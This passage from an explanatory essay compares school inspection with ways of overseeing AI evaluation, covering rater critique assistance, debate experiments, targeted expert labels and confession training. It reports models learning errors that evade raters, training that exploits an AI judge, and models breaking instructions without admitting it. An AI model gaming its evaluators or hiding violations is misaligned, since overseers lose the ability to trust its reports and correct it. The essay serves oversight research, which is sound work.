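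How a developer combines the criteria also matters. If she adds up the points, many small virtues can outweigh a dangerous error. If she requires a response to meet every criterion, one mistaken "no" from the grader makes a good response fail. Ofsted used the second kind of rule for its report cards, so a school had to meet all the standards for a grade to receive it. Tes' *How Ofsted is changing school inspection* (2026) reports that Ofsted announced in December 2026 that it would move away from this "secure-fit" approach and shorten inspectors' toolkits. School staff had criticized both the approach and the toolkits.

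### Giving raters an inspector's advantages

An inspector who doubts a head teacher's account can question her, open a cupboard or talk to another teacher. Developers can give raters some similar ways to check what they are told, and researchers have tested a few of these.

The easiest help to give raters is help with finding faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed raters model-written critiques of summaries, and the raters found about 50% more flaws. The benefit may be smaller if a developer then trains a model on the assisted raters' approval, because that model can learn to make errors that both the raters and the critiquing model miss.

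Letting raters ask questions is useful, but whom they can ask may matter more. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about stories they could not read in full. Some judges could question one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others heard two experts argue for opposite answers. Judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two. The second expert had a reason to expose the first one's errors, like the teachers' union that watched the contractors in Seattle. The experts were people, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate judges would be if the experts were models trained to win.

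Inspectors can also spend more time where they expect trouble. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how much this could help when experts correct an AI judge. In their simplest model, an expert's label corrects the judge's score only for the exact response the expert saw. Suppose the judge overrates 100 equally rare bad responses that together make up one in 1,000 of the original model's responses. Their theorem implies that if training is strong enough to exploit the judge, 70,000 labels on ordinary output would probably still leave the trained model giving bad responses more than 10% of the time. About 1,500 labels would probably be enough if the experts instead labeled responses the model is likely to write after training, as the team recommends. Real experts would need far fewer labels in both cases, because one comment can improve a rubric for many similar responses.

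Unannounced inspections are harder to reproduce in machine learning. The closest equivalent is for raters to read a random sample of real conversations, but they need users' permission and enough context to judge the result. The last message of a week-long coding project, for example, would not be enough.

A model that reports its own misconduct is the nearest equivalent to a staff member who volunteers information. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow its answer with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the one for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut did not lower the answer's reward. Pilots who report incidents to NASA have similar protection. On average across the researchers' tests, the model broke its instructions without admitting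 it in 4.4% of cases. Such reports can direct a rater to a problem she would not have found in a few minutes, but they can't reveal a mistake the model has not recognized.
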